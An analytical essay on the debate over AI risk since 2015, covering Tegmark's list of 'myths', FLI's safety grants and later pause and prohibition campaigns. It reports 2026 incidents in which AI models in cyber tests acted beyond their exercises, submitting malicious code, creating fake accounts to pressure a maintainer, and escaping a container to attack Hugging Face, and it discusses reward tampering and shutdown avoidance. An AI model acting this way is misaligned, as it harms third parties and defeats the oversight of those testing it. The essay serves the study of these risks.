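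Alexander Wissner-Gross, a physicist and computer scientist, went further and argued that a very intelligent machine would be kind. In Edge's *Engines Of Freedom*, he describes intelligence as a drive to keep as many future options open as possible. On this view, destructive acts are unintelligent because they are hard to undo and so close off options. The dam is a counterexample, because flooding the valley closes off every option the ants had but gives the builders more electricity and more options. The outcome depends on whose freedom the machine is maximising. Wissner-Gross partly concedes this when he recommends designing machines to maximise humanity's freedom instead of their own "for safety".

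Neither side had much evidence in 2015, but there is some now. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had left internet access on and switched the cyber safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, as AISI (2026) describes it, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept the code. No real-world harm resulted.

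This looks much like the anthill. The model had no grudge against the maintainer, who stood between it and the data. The model often reasoned that it was in a simulation, but Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the situation in simulated copies and found that its justifications for this belief were invalid. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when they asked it directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies.

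People made mistakes too. Cyber Daily reports that AISI had mistakenly set up the tasks with no apparent solution, which pushed the models towards more transgressive ones. AISI also said it had not been clear that testers needed to tell models with alignment training (training to behave as intended) to avoid manipulating people. Pinker can fairly point out that this is the feedback he predicted, since the failure was small, did no harm and led to tighter test conditions. But he also expected common sense to supply the safeguards, and in this case sensible people relied on a safeguard that didn't work.

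The same disagreement came up over the stolen credentials. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could exploit vulnerable software. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) recounts that the models instead hacked the systems around the test, escaped onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face went to the police before it knew who was responsible. The models were apparently trying to get information that would help them complete the task.

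In October 2026 Etzioni and Tegmark debated the incident in a video for the *New York Post*. In an earlier radio conversation on KUOW, they had agreed that *The Terminator* was a poor guide to the future. This time they disagreed about whether the incident showed rogue AI or human error, according to Etzioni (2026), in *Etzioni on AI*. It could have been both. OpenAI's staff built a flawed container, and the models got out through the flaw, though nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. A passive tool, such as a calculator, would have stayed inside. Etzioni and Tegmark did agree that companies can't be left to regulate themselves and that AI systems should get only the access they need.

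### "Humans deserve to be replaced"

Tegmark replies by asking how any parent would feel about a machine replacing their child, and whether they would like a say in the decision. The first question appeals to feeling, and a believer in machine succession could answer that parents are biased. The second is better because even if machines would make worthier inhabitants of the Earth, it doesn't follow that a few engineers may decide this for everyone else.

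Some influential people have held the view. Elon Musk testified in April 2026, in his lawsuit against OpenAI, that Google's co-founder Larry Page had called him a "specieist" in 2015 for favouring humans over the digital life of the future. Roytburg reports that Musk said OpenAI exists because of this insult. Musk had an interest in telling the story that way, but Tegmark reported the same accusation in his book *Life 3.0* (2017), where he described an argument he had witnessed between the two men. In his account, Page defended digital life as the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning who took part in the Puerto Rico conference, argued in a 2023 talk, "AI Succession", that people should prepare for a handover to AI but not fear it.

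Eliezer Yudkowsky's answer in his own Edge piece works better on people like Page and Sutton, because it doesn't depend on their preferring humans. In the passage that MIRI excerpts, he says he doesn't think silicon minds should be the slaves of carbon ones forever. But he argues that no amount of intelligence guarantees good values, because for any mind that prefers a galaxy of happy, varied beings to a galaxy of paperclips, one could build an equally intelligent mind with the opposite preference. Anyone who hopes for worthy successors therefore needs safety research to work out how to make them worthy.

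### "AI worriers don't understand how computers work"

Tegmark rejects the claim that people concerned about AI don't know how computers work. He writes that when someone mentioned it at the conference, "the assembled AI researchers laughed hard". This is a fair enough answer to the charge of ignorance, since Shane Legg and Stuart Russell do know how computers work.

Many of the people who disagreed with the worriers also understand computers. Brooks, for one, accused the worriers of mistaking performance for competence, a subtler error than ignorance and one that people who understand computers perfectly well can still make. The laughter doesn't show that nobody in the room was making it. On the other side, the software designer Kai Krause, whom MIRI also excerpts, called the whole idea of a single large machine overtaking anything "laughable".

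### What became of the list

FLI later reworked the list into its page of myths about advanced AI, and Tegmark used a version of it in *Life 3.0*. The reworked list keeps the tiger and ant examples and adds a heat-seeking missile as an example of a machine with a goal. The missile is more vivid than the original reply but still doesn't address Schank's point. FLI also paired the "impossible" entry with the myth that superintelligence by 2100 is inevitable. Another new entry treats "superintelligence is just years away" as a mythical worry and claims that it is at least decades away, which few forecasters would now say with confidence.

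Tegmark used the ant comparison again in an October 2026 interview with the physicist Brian Keating, which the Ukrainian news site InternetUA summarised in *Надрозумний ШІ може стати новим видом* (2026). He said that people keep horses because they find them useful or like them, but destroy ants that get in the way. He imagined robots deciding to cover California with data centres and treating residents who resist as an obstacle. He also repeated his earlier question to the parents, asking why people should agree to stop being in charge. In 2015 he argued only that people might lose control. He now places the burden of proof on those who expect to keep it, complaining that they never explain how they would control billions of machines that are faster and smarter than they are.

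A red herring is an irrelevant point that distracts from the real question. Gelernter's argument, the gun-toting robots and the charge of ignorance fit that description. The other views are relevant, even if Pinker and Schank were mistaken, because they concern whether machines will have dangerous subgoals, whether intelligence brings control and whether ordinary engineering will supply the safeguards. The answers directly affect how much safety research the world needs and what kind.

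In Tegmark's defence, he was complaining about blogs, and contributors didn't see one another's answers before submitting. That November, FLI also republished *What to think about machines that think* (Bensinger, 2015), MIRI's collection of extracts from the sceptics Brooks, Schank and Kosko, among others. In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark gave a better description of some of the people he disagreed with. He placed Ng and Brooks among the "techno-skeptics" and Page among the "digital utopians", and presented both groups as serious schools of thought with which his own disagreed.

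## What the Future of Life Institute did with the argument

Tegmark describes none of the research problems in his essay, but he had just helped to list them in the research priorities document, which he wrote with Stuart Russell and Daniel Dewey. Dewey studied machine superintelligence at Bostrom's institute in Oxford. FLI then paid 37 teams to work on such problems. Since 2023 it has also campaigned to slow AI development.

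### The research problems

Much of the document is about machines that existed in 2015 or soon would, so even people who thought superintelligence was a fantasy could work on the questions it raised about them. On economics, Russell and colleagues ask which jobs computers will take first, how this will affect wages and whether GDP would still be a useful measure in a heavily automated economy. They suggest studying what helps people flourish when they don't need to work, as was true of ancient aristocrats and is true of many citizens of Qatar today. On law and ethics, they ask whether anyone could enforce a ban on autonomous weapons, and how a self-driving car should weigh a small chance of injuring someone against a near-certain large repair bill.

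The computer science comes under four headings, one for each way that a system can fail to do what people want.

Verification means proving that a system meets its formal requirements ("Did I build the system right?"). The result is a theorem that if the environment satisfies the designers' assumptions, the system's behaviour will satisfy their requirements. The authors' example is seL4, the core of an operating system, which engineers have checked mathematically against a specification that rules out crashes and unsafe operations. A robot is harder to verify because its designers know only part of the world it will work in, and harder still if it learns. For very capable systems, the authors add a problem from logic. An AI that rewrites itself ought to prove first that the new version is safe, but Gödel showed that a consistent, sufficiently strong formal system can't prove its own consistency,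 so an AI has no straightforward way to certify a successor that reasons just as it does.

A system can pass this test and still behave badly if φ is false or ψ was the wrong thing to ask for. Validity is the study of such failures ("Did I build the right system?"). Suppose the designers of a robot vacuum cleaner tell it to clean up as much dirt as possible. It could collect the same ten grams a hundred times, tipping them out between passes, and clean up a kilogram while leaving the floor no cleaner than after the first pass. The designers should have asked for a clean floor. Such mistakes do more harm in more powerful systems, and a clever system might also tamper with the signal that rewards it. People can't write down everything they value, since programming even a literal version of the law was far beyond anyone's ability. The paper therefore suggests inverse reinforcement learning,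 in which a system watches what a person does and infers what the person wants.

Security means stopping outsiders from manipulating a system, for example through software bugs like Heartbleed, which exposed much of the web in 2014. In the long term the attack might come from the AI itself, so the authors propose research on "containers" for systems that nobody yet trusts. This was a good topic to choose, since OpenAI's models escaped from such a container in July 2026.

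Control covers what people can do once a system is running ("OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?"). In the short term, this includes working out how an automated car should hand control back to its driver. The long-term problem, which comes from Omohundro, is that a system with almost any task has a reason to avoid being switched off. The paper calls systems that don't resist shutdown or correction "corrigible" and suggests looking for goals or decision procedures that would produce them.

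The four questions apply to any capable machine, which partly answers Ng's worry about studying the wrong systems, but the proposed methods suit today's systems less well. The authors hoped to prove things about systems with separate modules for beliefs, goals and plans, and today's language models don't have that structure. Companies now rely heavily on interpretability (working out what happens inside a network) and on monitoring the reasoning a model writes down, and neither has a heading in the 2015 document.

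### Thirty-seven grants

On 15 January 2015, within days of the open letter, Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute (FLI) $10 million for research. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important", he explained in FLI's *$11M AI safety research program launched*. Most of the money was for technical work, and the rest was for fields such as economics, law and ethics (CSER, 2015). On 1 July, *And the winners are…* (Tegmark, 2015) announced that 37 teams, chosen from nearly 300 applicants, would share about $7 million over three years. Musk's donation supplied $6 million of this, and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, added $1,186,000 because it thought good proposals would otherwise go unfunded.

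Russell led one of the projects on learning human preferences from behaviour. Owain Evans led another, which tackled the existing algorithms' flawed assumption that people always act in the way that best serves their own aims. A system built on that assumption could infer that someone wants to smoke because they lit a cigarette, even if they are trying to quit. Evans wanted algorithms that allow for impulse, procrastination and bad planning.

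Thomas Dietterich, who had doubted the intelligence explosion in his Edge answer, got a grant for work on "unknown unknowns", things a system's designers never thought of. His system would detect unfamiliar situations, rule out unsafe actions before looking for the best action, and ask people for help.

Owen Cotton-Barratt's project examined whether people should work on distant problems now, a step Tegmark had skipped in his argument. In his summary, he gave two reasons to favor near-term problems. Nobody will get a second chance to work on them, while others can join the work on long-term problems later, and he expected superintelligent systems to have different designs from the AI systems of 2015. But he also thought distant questions are neglected because people are "near-sighted". He planned to estimate the size of these effects and work out what to fund.

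The largest grant, $1.5 million or about a fifth of the total, went to Bostrom for a joint Oxford-Cambridge centre on AI policy. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) predicted that it would make his Future of Humanity Institute the largest in the world working on smarter-than-human AI. (The university closed the institute in 2024.)

### Was it money well spent?

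The fullest assessment comes from Open Philanthropy, which had helped to run the programme. Its staff helped to set budgets, and its adviser Dario Amodei, who now heads Anthropic, sat on the review panel. Dewey had co-written the research priorities document and helped FLI to administer the competition. By 2017 he worked for Open Philanthropy, and many of the judgements in its second assessment are his. FLI's staff also read both assessments before publication. Praise would be expected given these connections, so the criticisms deserve more weight.

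In Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), the staff wrote that they were very pleased with the applications overall, but had found significantly fewer very strong ones in the first round than FLI's information implied. FLI had told finalists that proposals under $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and several applicants considered withdrawing. Some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between rounds, which Open Philanthropy suspected was partly why deep learning was "somewhat under-represented" among the winners. The gap mattered because deep learning is the method behind every leading model today. Ng's fear about the wrong systems therefore partly came true, although ignorance of the future wasn't the whole cause. The method's importance was already clear in 2015, and three pioneers of deep learning had signed the letter that January.

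The second assessment, Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), came out a year and a half into the projects. By FLI's count, grantees had produced 43 peer-reviewed papers and had organised or taken part in 87 workshops. These figures measure activity and are weak evidence of whether AI became safer. Dewey thought four projects were particularly likely to help the field grow, and nine others looked promising enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them itself. Those 13 were about a third of the 37, and the staff had low confidence even in this assessment because they hadn't examined the projects in depth. Eight grants had gone to people or groups in the effective altruism community, a movement devoted to doing as much good as possible, who might well have done similar work anyway.

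Many projects ran for three years on an average of about $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy said it would expect one graduate student to cost. Open Philanthropy had also become more worried about researchers who call their work safety research when they would have done it anyway. The two problems are probably related, because a professor who can't afford to hire anyone new will find it hard to start a new project.

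The programme may have done more good indirectly. The National Science Foundation, which funds much of American academic research, contacted Russell partly because of the open letter, and he argued for putting language like FLI's into one of its calls for proposals. Open Philanthropy also thought the publicity might have contributed to an explainable AI programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, but had no specific evidence of this.

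A result that came after the assessment may matter more. Paul Christiano had a grant to study how a system could act as its human operator would have wanted without asking every time. In June 2017 he and Amodei, with colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind, published a method for training systems on people's judgements of their behaviour, and OpenAI later used a version of it to make ChatGPT. Crediting FLI with that would be too generous, since both men already cared about the problem and had OpenAI's support. But the method is a good counterexample to the idea that nobody in 2015 could work productively on the safety of later systems.

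### From research to restraint

In a March 2023 letter, FLI asked all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months before training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Musk, Russell and Bengio signed it. Six months later Tegmark said in Semafor's *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact* that AI had progressed much faster than many people expected. His main goal had been to let people talk about slowing down without fear of being called "Luddite scaremongers".

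No laboratory paused. Tegmark told The Guardian that many executives privately wanted to pause, but that competition had trapped them in a "race to the bottom" and none could stop alone. In 2015, FLI had taken the speed of AI development as given and tried to speed up safety research by funding it. If Tegmark was right about the competition, that isn't enough, because a company that waits for the results will lose ground to one that doesn't.

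In the earlier illustration with the Müller-Bostrom dates, starting research in 2015 instead of 2025 lowered the chance that AI arrives before the safety research is finished from 50% to 39%, if each early year was worth half a later year. Starting in 2025 but delaying AI by ten years lowers it to 28%, because researchers get ten more years at full value. This assumes that research stays equally useful during the delay, but if a pause also keeps the machines primitive, researchers would again be studying the wrong systems.

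FLI's next request, the Statement on Superintelligence, was much larger. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported its publication on 22 October 2025. The signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable and there is "strong public buy-in". The Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, later counted more than 50,000 signatories. Russell, who signed, denied that this was a ban in the usual sense and called it a proposal to require adequate safety measures. He has a point, since the statement makes the research of 2015 a condition for going ahead. There was no such condition in 2015, when companies could build whatever they liked while researchers worked on safety.

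Tegmark oversold the public support when he said in FLI's press release that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The release, which Hardin (2026) reproduces in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, reports that 5% of respondents to FLI's poll supported the status quo of unregulated development, and 64% thought superintelligence should wait until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. He should have used the 64% figure, which is a solid majority.

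By 2026 FLI was building a political movement. On 4 March, after a meeting in New Orleans, it launched *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) with unions, churches and campaigners from the left and right. The declaration repeats the call for a prohibition and adds 32 other principles, including off-switches for powerful systems, no legal personhood for AI and criminal penalties for some executives. Over 900 people have signed it, including Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) mentions an FLI advertising campaign with a budget of up to $8 million, more than all 37 research teams received in 2015, before adjusting for inflation. After the Senate elections in November, FLI's head of US policy issued a statement headlined "The pro-human movement is winning" (Kleinman, 2026).

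FLI also grades AI companies. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. (Musk, who paid for most of the 2015 grants, founded xAI the same month he signed the pause letter.) Grades were lowest for existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of very capable AI. Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+, Google DeepMind a D and the other six an F. The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models approached certain danger thresholds.

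The grades are partly a matter of opinion. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that FLI has long campaigned on these risks and that several reviewers share its concerns. One of them is Russell, who co-wrote the 2015 priorities. Four companies didn't answer FLI's survey, and Mistral complained that the method penalises companies that let customers add their own safeguards. The weakened pledges are stronger evidence because anyone can compare the old and new versions.

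Tegmark is gloomy about how far research has come. In a June 2025 interview, reposted in the Lifeboat Foundation's *Can We Prevent AI Superintelligence From Controlling Us?* (2025), he called it "the painful truth" that people are much closer to building such machines than to controlling them. He discussed the loss of control again in November 2026 on the Future of Life Institute's podcast, in *What Rogue AI Bot Swarms Reveal About Losing Control (with Max Tegmark)*. By his account, wisdom is losing the race he describes between power and wisdom. The 2015 grants weren't necessarily a mistake, since the gap might be wider without them, and $10 million was never going to match what companies spent on making AI more capable.

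### Those who did not follow

Some people who signed the 2015 letter did not support the pause letter. In April 2023 Yann LeCun joined Ng for a public conversation called "Why the 6-month AI Pause is a Bad Idea". LeCun was willing to let governments regulate products but not hold up research. Ng had argued that only governments could enforce a moratorium, and that it would be terrible policy for them to halt a technology they don't understand. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who also signed in 2015, refused to sign the pause letter because he thought six months was far too short and wanted an indefinite worldwide halt. All of them could support the 2015 letter because it called only for research.

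Others came to agree in part. Hinton didn't sign in 2023 but did in 2025. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who joined Microsoft in 2024 to run its consumer AI business, signed the 2026 declaration, which includes a prohibition. Etzioni shares Tegmark's distrust of self-regulation but still calls him a "doomer".

Tegmark has also annoyed people who share his fears. In a LessWrong forum post, *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, he divided them into those who want to race to superintelligence safely and those who don't want to race. A reply, *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, called this framing counterproductive. One commenter thought the disagreement well worth discussing but objected to a title that encourages people to pick sides. The objection has some force, because a researcher at an AI company can want a worldwide slowdown and still think it useful to make the next model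 safer in case the slowdown doesn't happen.

The hardest problem for the new remedy is getting governments to agree to it. In September 2026, after technology executives had themselves called for a slowdown, Trump rejected the idea because he wanted to beat China, according to *Trump's Uninformed Blundering About the AI Slowdown Could Literally Threaten Humankind's Future* (Tangermann, 2026). The Chinese government dismissed the same calls as "fear-mongering", according to *Chinese Government Dismisses Tech Billionaire Calls for an AI Slowdown as "Fear-Mongering"* (Wilkins, 2026). Tegmark answers that a race to build machines nobody can control is a "suicide race", which neither country has any reason to win, and that enough public pressure could make governments see this. This is a good answer for governments that believe the machines will be uncontrollable, but in September neither Washington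 nor Beijing was acting as if it believed that.
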